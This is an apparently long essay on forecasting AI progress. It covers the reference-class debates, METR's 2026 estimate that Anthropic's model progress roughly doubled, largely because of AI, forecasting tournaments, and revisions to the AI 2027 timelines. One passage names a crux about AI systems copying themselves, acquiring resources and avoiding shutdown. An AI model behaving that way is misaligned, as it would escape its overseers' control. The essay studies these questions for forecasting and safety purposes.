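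Yudkowsky replied that a record of past cases is a good guide only when the same causes are still at work. It works for Christmas shopping and student essays because each new case resembles the earlier ones. Nothing in the history of farming or industry involved a mind rewriting the process that produced it, so he saw no reason to expect the old pattern to hold. He proposed a "weak inside view", in which the forecaster identifies the biggest change in the underlying causes and says which direction it pushes, without claiming to know dates or amounts. He also complained of "reference class tennis", in which each side picks the class that gives the answer it wants.

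Hanson had anticipated this reply. He wrote that people usually defend the inside view by explaining why their own case is exceptional, and recalled the claims that the old rules did not apply to dotcom companies.

A forecaster who accepts only concepts that past cases have confirmed will miss any cause that really is new. But if new causes are exempt from testing, a forecaster can exempt anything. Yudkowsky later proposed that a comparison is only an analogy, not a reference class, if the new case differs from the old ones more than they differ from one another. Hanson's class seems to fail this test, although foraging and factory work are already so different that it is hard to be sure. Yudkowsky's own comparisons with evolution and human intelligence do no better on it.

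Later AI has partly vindicated both Hanson and Yudkowsky. Hanson was right that progress would be gradual for a long time and would depend on large investment. The trend in METR's time horizons has been fairly steady, and El Louadi cites studies in which performance improved smoothly as training grew by more than six orders of magnitude. El Louadi also argues that people, not models, originated every major advance in design from 2023 to 2025. Econlib (2013), siding with Hanson, predicted that any superintelligence would arrive in a gradual and decentralised way. The prediction of decentralisation has held up less well, since by El Louadi's figures four firms control 90% of the computing power. Hanson also guessed poorly about how AI would be built. Yudkowsky and Hanson's e-book of the debate includes Hanson's post "I Heart Cyc", about a project in which people wrote down common-sense knowledge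 by hand, while today's systems learn theirs from data.

Yudkowsky was right that learning systems could abruptly overtake decades of human work, at least in narrow fields, as AlphaZero did in chess. He was also right to focus on AI research done by AI, which Chan and colleagues now treat as the main route to an intelligence explosion. But he had pictured a program rewriting its own code, whereas in the 2010s systems improved mainly because people trained larger ones on more data. He has since conceded that AI systems became capable and general much faster and earlier than in the picture he defended against Hanson.

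None of this settles their main disagreement. Progress was gradual for years while people did the research, as Hanson expected, but that is also compatible with an explosion that begins once AI can do the research itself. El Louadi's evidence has the same limitation, and some of it is out of date. He points out that yearly gains on one well-known test fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, but gains have to shrink as scores approach the maximum. He also wrote before Anthropic reported that AI wrote most of the company's code.

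### What people mean by "outside view"

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated actual past cases, but Daniel Kokotajlo has since argued that many people who appeal to the outside view have no reference class in mind. He listed things he had heard people call the outside view, including extending a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias and distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. A well-known model of AI timelines appeared both on this list and on his list of inside views. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses of the term involved a reference class.

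Kokotajlo objects that calling these methods "the outside view" gives them credibility they haven't earned. The experiments that made the outside view respectable used very similar cases, so they don't show whether we can trust a feeling that a forecast is too strange. He therefore wants people to drop the phrase and name the method they are using. One reader replied that most intellectuals still pay too little attention to past cases, and that saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view" would be enough. That would help with the reference-class problem, since "the" suggests that there is only one class to choose. But Kokotajlo's proposal has the further advantage of prompting people to ask which cases the speaker has in mind.

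Fisher and Severini argue that the dispute over whether AI will transform society is fundamentally a disagreement about the history of technology, although it appears to be about technical facts. One side sees that history as a long acceleration, and the other sees it as a series of S-shaped curves that level off. The choice of cases is hard to settle because neither side can prove its view from the record. Ray Kurzweil and the physicist Theodore Modis, for example, looked at much of the same data and disagreed about whether it showed an exponential or the middle of an S-curve. Modis has also misjudged where an S-curve would level off. In 2005 he fitted one to internet adoption and expected a ceiling of about 72%, but about 92% of Americans are now online.

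They describe three possible worlds. In the first, obstacles to innovation grow faster than innovations do, and progress stagnates. In the second, the two grow at the same pace. In the third, innovations grow faster than obstacles, and progress accelerates. They think the burden of proof falls on people who expect acceleration, because those people have to show that non-biological intelligence is possible, that the historical process stays much the same over the long run, and that technology will keep growing exponentially.

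This is a fair criticism of Kurzweil. It fits the newer arguments less well, because Chan and colleagues' argument depends on returns to AI research being high enough once machines do the work, rather than on history following a law, and researchers can at least try to measure those returns. Expecting steady growth is also an extrapolation, as Karnofsky points out, so it needs defending too. But Fisher and Severini do explain how two well-informed people who agree about every benchmark can still reach opposite forecasts by starting from different reference classes.

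### Using several classes at once

Since no class is clearly the right one, Davidson recommends using several:

1. List the classes that seem relevant to the question.
2. Work out what each implies, using whatever data exist.
3. Weight each answer by how relevant the class is, and combine them.

Writing down the reference classes and their weights before calculating anything makes it harder to switch to whichever class favors one's view. The forecaster should also estimate the date, speed and consequences of the transition separately, because a class that is useful for one may not be useful for another. Mathematical conjectures, for example, may help estimate how long hard problems take to solve, but not how fast an economy can grow afterwards.

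Suppose someone averages two of Davidson's estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036, the 12% from the optimistic reading of scientific fields and the 6% from mathematical conjectures. Equal weights give 9%. Giving the conjectures 80% of the weight gives about 7%. The choice of weights matters less here than the choice to use these two classes and not others.

That decision is the rule's weakest point. Davidson says he picked his four classes because he could extract numbers from them, not because they were the most relevant. The classes overlap, too. The Industrial Revolution can count as a technology, a growth mode and a transformation of society, so a forecaster who uses all three classes counts it three times. A weighted average also always lies between the lowest and highest answers on the list. If AI that does AI research has no precedent, the right answer may lie outside that range, and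 adding more past cases will not bring it inside.

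## Is AI progress already speeding up because of AI?

If AI research done by AI has no precedent, the best evidence about it comes from the companies where it has begun. They can measure how fast their models improve and how much of the work AI does, but they rarely let outsiders examine this evidence. Anthropic made an exception for METR, whose staff worked on a study there from 12 August to 29 October 2026. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI is probably the main reason.

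### METR's study of Anthropic

METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people to the study and took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic staff. Anthropic also showed it test scores for unreleased models and data on training methods, computing power, headcount and spending on AI agents, but turned down a few requests. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

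The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score designed by the research group Epoch AI that combines the results of many tests. If progress is steady, the scores of successive leading models rise along a straight line. METR estimates that Anthropic's line has been 1.9 times as steep since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic seems to have made as much progress on these tests in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

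METR's overall estimate also draws on the interviews and the internal data. Most of the team thinks that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR notes that a large acceleration would be surprising because research has diminishing returns and depends on computing power, so some other input would have to grow remarkably fast. METR is confident that the computing power used for training did not start growing faster, which leaves AI's own work as an obvious candidate for that input.

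Readers cannot check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about a hundred pages, and Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, said the details were commercially sensitive and might give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. We therefore have to rely on METR's judgement, but METR says much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its team members disagreed with one another.

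The arrangement had other weaknesses. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. These weaknesses would matter less if anyone could repeat the analysis, though they don't show that the estimate is wrong.

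### How firm is the doubling?

The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 understates the real uncertainty because it covers only errors in each model's score. An index like this also has to place easy and hard tests on one scale, and the further apart it places the hardest tests, the more progress the newest models seem to have made by passing them. Brinsa reports that different assumptions about difficulty give anything from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

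The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

A slow start could also exaggerate the speed-up. Suppose the usual pace in the industry is 14 points a year, and one company used to gain only 10 a year but now gains 19. It is improving 1.9 times as fast as before, but only about a third faster than the usual pace. METR lists an unusually slow period from 2023 to 2025 among the reasons its estimate may be too high.

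Another possibility is a single jump. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it reported that its leading models up to Opus 4.6 had gained about 13.6 points a year on its index. Claude Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that trend, but Opus 4.7, a later and less capable model, was only 1.0 above it. A 5.8-point jump in an otherwise ordinary year would raise that year's gain to 19.4 points, 1.4 times the usual amount, even if the old pace then resumed.

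Anthropic's newest models make it less likely that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and then returned to its old pace. Between July and October, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), thezvi argues that the released models alone were compatible with a single jump, but that the unreleased ones rule it out. METR says only that they make a lasting change more plausible. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 (the technical document published with the model) had put the acceleration at 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes the unreleased models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains.

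The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, which are also the easiest for developers to train models to do. Gains on these tasks may not carry over to work with no clear right answer, such as deciding which line of research to pursue. However, METR found signs that growth in the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects, and that some growth rates have risen further in recent months. Overall, some acceleration at Anthropic seems likely. A factor of two is a reasonable central guess, but the published evidence alone does not justify much confidence in it.

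### How much of it is due to AI?

METR guesses that about 80% of the present acceleration is due to AI. If Anthropic is progressing at twice its old pace, it would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's contribution. METR calls the 80% figure very uncertain, and Anthropic's staff do not agree on one. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try many more ideas. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up.

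METR also thinks that other causes played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's contribution has grown since. The pace could have stayed constant since October 2025 only if those other causes faded as AI's contribution grew. Otherwise, the pace is still rising, and an average of 1.9 over the year understates the current pace.

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains in their own work. In emoji polls on Slack, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because respondents gave their answers little thought and people are poor judges of how much AI helps them.

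Even if an answer of 12 is accurate, research may be going only twice as fast. Suppose AI makes people 12 times as fast at tasks that used to take 55% of research time, and the rest, such as waiting for training runs, takes as long as before. The same research then takes 0.45 + 0.55/12, or about half, of the time it used to take.

METR had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a survey. In February 2026, Anthropic argued in a risk report that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or any weaker Anthropic model causing a catastrophe by automating research. Reviewing the report in May, METR (2026) objected that the survey had too few respondents, its answer options were too coarse and its questions were badly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More importantly, Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before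 fully automating it.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests and the lack of public reports of such automation supported that conclusion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* added that Anthropic's case relied substantially on evidence the company had not published.

Anthropic also measures automation more directly, though imperfectly. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it counts the quantity of code, not its quality. According to The Decoder, the median estimate in a March survey of 130 employees was that Mythos Preview quadrupled their output, and Anthropic thought the true figure was a little lower.

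A more informative measure is the share of research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that it rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. But Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and a quarter of the tasks may not account for a quarter of the progress. OpenAI reports that by mid-August its coding agents ran for 3.1 working days for every day worked by a human, but Li and colleagues note that this measures activity, not how much useful research the agents do. The figure also rose partly because OpenAI had more computing power.

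These figures show AI doing a rapidly growing amount of work, mostly as an assistant. METR reports that AI cannot yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. Some researchers described "signs of life", early indications that it might soon do so.

METR found no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next twelve months, whether in algorithms, data, or computing power for training and experiments. It concludes that there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration. However, its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, and it says it is not confident in its current view. Anthropic redacted the details, so outsiders cannot tell how close any of these limits came to holding back progress.

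### What outsiders can see

The public evidence is clearer for an earlier acceleration than for the one METR describes. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. Those models appeared in 2024, when AI systems did little AI research, so this acceleration is weak evidence for the feedback loop.

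Since then, the best score on Epoch's public index has risen quite steadily. In September 2026, Epoch estimated the trend since September 2024 at about 14 points a year. The top score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. If the pace for the whole industry had doubled to 28 points a year in October 2025, the best public model would have scored about 178.

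Both findings can be right because they describe different sets of models. Epoch follows the best released model from any company, while METR followed one company and included models that only that company's staff can use. METR dated models by when most employees got access to them, so improvements appear earlier in its data than in public data. Anthropic could also have improved twice as fast for a while by catching up with the leaders, which would not have made the top score rise any faster. The explanation based on unreleased models is testable. If it is right and Anthropic releases Models 2, 3 and 4, or their successors, they should score well above the old trend on the public index.

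Unreleased models can't explain all the contrary evidence. In September, Ramez Naam looked at how OpenAI's models performed on real tasks from its own research and judged the results flat. Chan and colleagues similarly note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced people can solve in hours or days. METR did not study OpenAI, so it has no internal data to compare with these results. But the results concern what AI can do by itself, and METR also found that AI can't yet do the most important work by itself. They are therefore good evidence that full automation has not arrived, but much weaker evidence against the claim that researchers with AI assistants now make progress twice as fast.

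Revenue is another public sign that can mislead. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026. This total would accelerate even if neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's growth rate had changed, because OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so Anthropic made up a growing share of the total.

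Anthropic's public statements were more cautious than METR's report. In August it said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5, according to thezvi. The private version of the August report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version.

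METR said, in effect, that "roughly two" would have been a better description of the acceleration than "less than two". It concluded that Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). The gap between 1.97 and "not yet 2" is far too small to matter to a forecaster, given a plausible range of 1.3 to 3, but it matters more for Anthropic's safety commitments. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

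### What would count as a change of regime?

The clearest sign of an intelligence explosion would be a pace of progress that keeps rising, say from twice the old rate to three times and then five, while staff numbers and chip supply grow no faster than before. A doubled pace does not by itself mean that an explosion has started. If AI assistants make researchers twice as productive and then stop getting more useful, progress settles at a faster, steady rate.

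Anthropic's data meet part of this test. The pace of progress has apparently risen, and faster growth in training compute did not cause the rise. But Anthropic has also been hiring, which could explain some of it, and a single estimate for the past year cannot show whether the pace is still rising.

To help detect the start of an explosion, Chan and colleagues propose that companies report the extent of automation, such as the fraction of research contributions that AI systems produce, and the pace of progress, such as improvements in the efficiency of algorithms. Either measure could mislead on its own. AI might do most of the work on minor problems without affecting the pace, and the pace might rise because a company hired well or made one lucky discovery. If both rise together over several generations of models, the case that AI is speeding up its own development is much stronger.

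They also want data to help predict whether an explosion is possible. To estimate the returns to research effort, r, economists need to know how companies divide their research spending between people, computing for experiments and computing for running AI researchers. Regulators would also need to know how much training runs and other slow steps delay the work. Existing reporting rules mostly do not cover this, and voluntary reports are patchy. Anthropic has published a figure for the extent of automation, but it redacted METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, which are the closest thing to a direct measure of the pace.

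### How early could anyone see it?

Even the ideal observer imagined by Li and colleagues needs time to distinguish real acceleration from a run of luck, because several discoveries can come close together when the underlying rate has not changed. Their detection formula for large samples is

n ≈ (12z²)^(1/3) × ℓ^(−2/3)

Here n is the number of improvements, z depends on how often the observer is willing to be wrong (1.645 for a 5% chance of error), and ℓ measures how much each improvement speeds up the arrival of the next. Weaker feedback takes more improvements to detect, but the number needed grows less than proportionally. If each improvement adds an eighth as much acceleration, the observer needs four times as many improvements.

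The result assumes an all-seeing observer who knows the original rate and the strength of any acceleration. It also assumes that improvements arrive at random and independently, and that each multiplies software quality by the same factor. The observer decides once, after a number of improvements fixed in advance.

The size of the improvements makes a large difference. These figures apply the formula to the central estimates of Chan and colleagues, with a 5% chance of error:

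| Size of each improvement | Number needed | Software by then | Average time taken | Average time to infinity in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 129 | 3.6 times better | 6.6 months | 17 months |
| 10% | 29 | 16 times better | 11 months | 17 months |
| 100% | 8 | 256 times better | 17 months | 19 months |

The ideal observer can recognise an explosion with more than half of the time left if progress comes in many small steps, but with almost none left if it comes in doublings. The last row is rough, because the formula is less accurate for small numbers. The model describes AI research after full automation, so none of these periods has started yet.

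Real observers do not even know the original rate, as the dispute over Anthropic's slow baseline shows. METR's estimate suggests how large a change they could detect. Chan and colleagues' estimates imply that, after full automation, each doubling of software quality would raise the pace of progress by 31%. One doubling would take METR's present figure from 2 to 2.6 times the old rate, which is still inside METR's interval, and a second would take it to 3.4, just outside. But METR needed models released over about a year to estimate the present slope, and in a fast transition two doublings would take only months.

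The measures of automation could therefore give an earlier warning than the index, because AI has to do the research before it can speed the research up. Anthropic's supervised-automation share rose from 1% to 26% in five months, a change too large for any plausible error in the ratings to hide. But nobody knows how large the share must be before research speeds up.

As the date approached, forecasts of it might not get much more precise relative to the time left. In Li and colleagues' model, the uncertainty of an observer who knows every parameter stays a fixed fraction of the expected time remaining. If each improvement is 10%, the standard deviation is about 14% of that time, which is more than two months when 17 months remain and more than two days when 17 days remain.

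## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress and AI risk been?

Since the 1950s, people have published predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More recently, researchers have asked forecasters hundreds of narrower questions with fixed deadlines, and some of those deadlines have now passed.

### Dates for human-level AI since 1950

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012) reviewed 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction. In a well-known example, Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

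Armstrong and Sotala found that experts and non-experts predicted similar dates for AI, and that predictions that had already failed closely resembled those whose dates had not yet passed. They did not find support for the popular theory that people tend to predict AI will arrive in time for their own old age.

The collection probably makes forecasters look more optimistic than they were, because someone who thinks AI is two centuries away has little reason to publish a date. It is still good evidence that an expert's predicted date is of little use by itself, but it doesn't show that AI will always be twenty years away. Someone who predicted every year that AI would not arrive in the next fifteen years would have been right for decades, but would be wrong in each of the last fifteen years before it arrived.

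### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About half were superforecasters, people with top records on short-range questions, mostly about politics and economics. The rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change or extreme risks in general. The institute says participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, and that it rewarded both accuracy and arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

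According to Longterm Wiki, the median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Months of structured debate hardly brought the two groups closer.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well on those questions overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so than experts. The table shows the probability each group gave to progress being at least as fast as it was.

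| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind achieved gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The median superforecaster had expected this in 2035 and the median expert in 2030.

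If forecasters are well calibrated, these percentages should average about 50% over many unrelated questions. An average of 9.7% is far too low, but the four questions are closely related. One period of unexpectedly fast progress in language models would have raised all four results, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four independent ones. The same participants overestimated progress in hydrogen and carbon capture, so general caution about technology does not explain the error.

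The institute found no clear relationship between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risk, so the experts' greater accuracy on those questions doesn't show that they were also closer to the truth about extinction. Someone can underestimate how well AI will do on tests and still be right that even very capable AI would be unlikely to kill everyone.

### Sceptics against the concerned

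The institute then tried to find out why people disagreed so much. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), it ran an adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents agree in advance on how to investigate their dispute. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI, all experts on the subject, and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks in 2023, they read and discussed one another's arguments and looked for the questions that divided them.

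Neither group moved much. At the end, the concerned group's median chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%, a gap of more than 160-fold. (Existential catastrophe here includes an extreme collapse of civilisation as well as extinction.)

Participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But the participants' own estimates implied that learning the answer would narrow the gap of twenty percentage points by only about one point. A crux has a small expected effect if people think the surprising answer is unlikely, or if that answer wouldn't change their minds much.

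Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important fields by 2100. Their long-run forecasts of harm were also fairly similar. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned 40%, that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, for example through a major fall in population or very low well-being. The groups disagreed more about how quickly things would go wrong and whether people would respond in time. The sceptics also started from the fact that extinction is rare and wanted strong evidence before forecasting a much higher risk, while the concerned thought the rarity of past extinctions would be a poor guide once something more intelligent than people arrived.

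More accurate near-term forecasts might therefore not lead the two groups to agree. The study had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so it doesn't show how common these views are. But it is good evidence that ignorance of the other side's arguments was not the cause of the disagreement.

### The 2026 expert panel

The institute now surveys a standing panel of experts and superforecasters. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If AGI does arrive by then, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Under the survey's demanding definition, AGI must outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) concludes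 from recent test results that the median expert appears to be substantially underestimating progress.

Benjamin Todd, a panellist who co-founded 80,000 Hours, compared the panel's forecasts and his own with results up to October. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports several large misses:

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
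| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most forecasters: 4% at the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

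On both tests, Todd had been more optimistic than most of the panel. AI researchers did no better on mathematics. A December 2024 survey asked more than a thousand of them when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, and the median answer was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though full validation of the proof could take years. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

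The timing of his comparison makes forecasters look somewhat worse than they may prove to be. A forecast for the end of 2026 can be proved too low in July, but no one can show it was too high until the year is over. Todd thinks one of his own forecasts, $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by December, may be too high. Any count made in October will leave out errors of that kind.

Even so, the two test results were too far above the forecasts for timing to explain them. Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. In early 2025 he did not know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the old and new ones, but the new rate continued. He had also treated scores as if they rose by a fixed number of points, when an improvement from 2% to 4% may be equivalent to one from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%.

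Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP and employment. Their errors were mainly about what AI can do and how much AI companies earn. A forecaster could have underestimated both and still been right that most people's working lives would change little.

The leaders of AI companies were too optimistic, though only slightly, according to Todd. For events they expected within six months, a forecast of six to eighteen months would have done well. This correction is useful for recent claims, but it is based on a year and a half of unusually fast progress, and these leaders have a financial interest in optimism.

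### From "AI 2027" to later dates

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts in public more often than almost anyone else. Its head, Daniel Kokotajlo, first became known for a 2021 blog post, *What 2026 Looks Like*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by a contributor to AI 2027, says that the post got most things right, two years before most people had talked to an AI. Kokotajlo had expected American limits on chip exports to China in 2024 and an AI that beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both came in 2022. He also predicted a rise in AI propaganda that did not happen.

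In April 2025, he and his colleagues published a sequel, "AI 2027", in which AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 the agents become good enough at coding to speed up AI research substantially. An intelligence explosion then takes them past human level in mid-2027 and to superintelligence by early 2028.

Many readers took 2027 as the date by which the authors thought this would probably happen. It was closer to their modal year, the single most likely one, and a mode can be much earlier than a median. Suppose that a forecaster gives an event these chances:

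- 4% in 2026
- 16% in 2027
- 14% in 2028
- 10% in 2029
- 8% in 2030
- 48% spread thinly over later years, or never

The mode is 2027, the most likely single year. The median is 2030, when the cumulative probability passes 50%. This forecaster would offer four-to-one odds against the event happening by the end of 2027. Medians for advanced AI tend to come after modes because the event could happen many decades after the mode but not many decades before it.

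Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication Kokotajlo's median was later, which is presumably why Astral Codex Ten subtitled its announcement "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". The forecasting company FutureSearch (2025), which worked on the scenario's timeline forecast, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters did.

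AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), published in December, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the project's previous model had. One main reason was a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before fully automating it. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian report based on The Guardian's coverage, said the forecasters now expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034.

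Some of this coverage exaggerated the change by comparing the scenario's modal year with the new model's median. The forecasters also disagreed, so the headline date depended partly on whose assumptions the model used. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) tried to correct these misunderstandings in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. They also changed the public model's default assumptions from Lifland's to Kokotajlo's to reduce confusion.

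### Grading the scenario

Early in 2026 the project compared its scenario with events and estimated that progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. Second Thoughts points out that this average combined very different measures. Revenue at the leading companies was at 80% of the prediction, but uplift, which is how much AI speeds up its developers' work, was at only 17%. Much of the 65% came from test scores and data centre construction, which are weaker evidence of how useful AI is.

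In reply to a comment on the grading, the AI Futures Project attributed part of the shortfall to a mistaken starting point. It wrote the scenario before METR published its 2025 experiment, in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, and so it assumed too much uplift in early 2025. By late that year, the group thought uplift had only just reached the level it had first assumed. It argued that this made the grade unfairly harsh, but the low mark seems fair because estimating the present correctly is part of forecasting.

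By August 2026, the project estimated that AI was progressing at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, according to Todd, who counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts he reviewed. The scenario underestimated revenue, projecting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

### The dates move earlier

The project had been moving its forecasts earlier since the spring. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because METR had released a new edition of its time-horizon data. The milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming.

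Time horizons have serious weaknesses for this purpose, as Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in August in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would have, and forecasters disagree about whether the horizon's growth will speed up. Lifland and his colleagues therefore added a method based on coding uplift. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they track the part above 1, which doubles when uplift rises from 1.2 to 1.4. They project further doublings until uplift reaches the level they expect from an automated coder. The new method made their dates slightly earlier, and they said they were somewhat more confident in those dates.

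Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their forecast much more in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November. They now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They mean an AI system that a company would choose over the best human research team in the world if it could keep only one. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given a 50% chance of this before 2029. Lifland's median moved from about 2030 to 2027, according to thezvi. The update also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

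The largest single reason was METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI is now multiplying Anthropic's pace of progress by 1.7, which is five months ahead of the "AI 2027" scenario. In August their model had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November, even with Kokotajlo's assumptions. They then tried several ways of estimating when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive:

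| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the rise in the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up from each extra point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only those runs of their own model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

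The dates agree fairly well, but the methods are not independent. Most of them use evidence about the same company over the same few months. If METR's central estimate is too high, several of these dates are probably too early.

The last method also relies on the model when there is most reason to doubt it. When an event happens that the model gave less than a 4% chance, either something unlikely has occurred or the model is wrong. Keeping only the runs that match the event assumes that the model is right about what follows. A search for errors in the model produced no strong conclusions. The forecast of 2027 does not depend on this method alone, since the simpler extrapolations mostly give the same year.

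### Other reactions to METR's report

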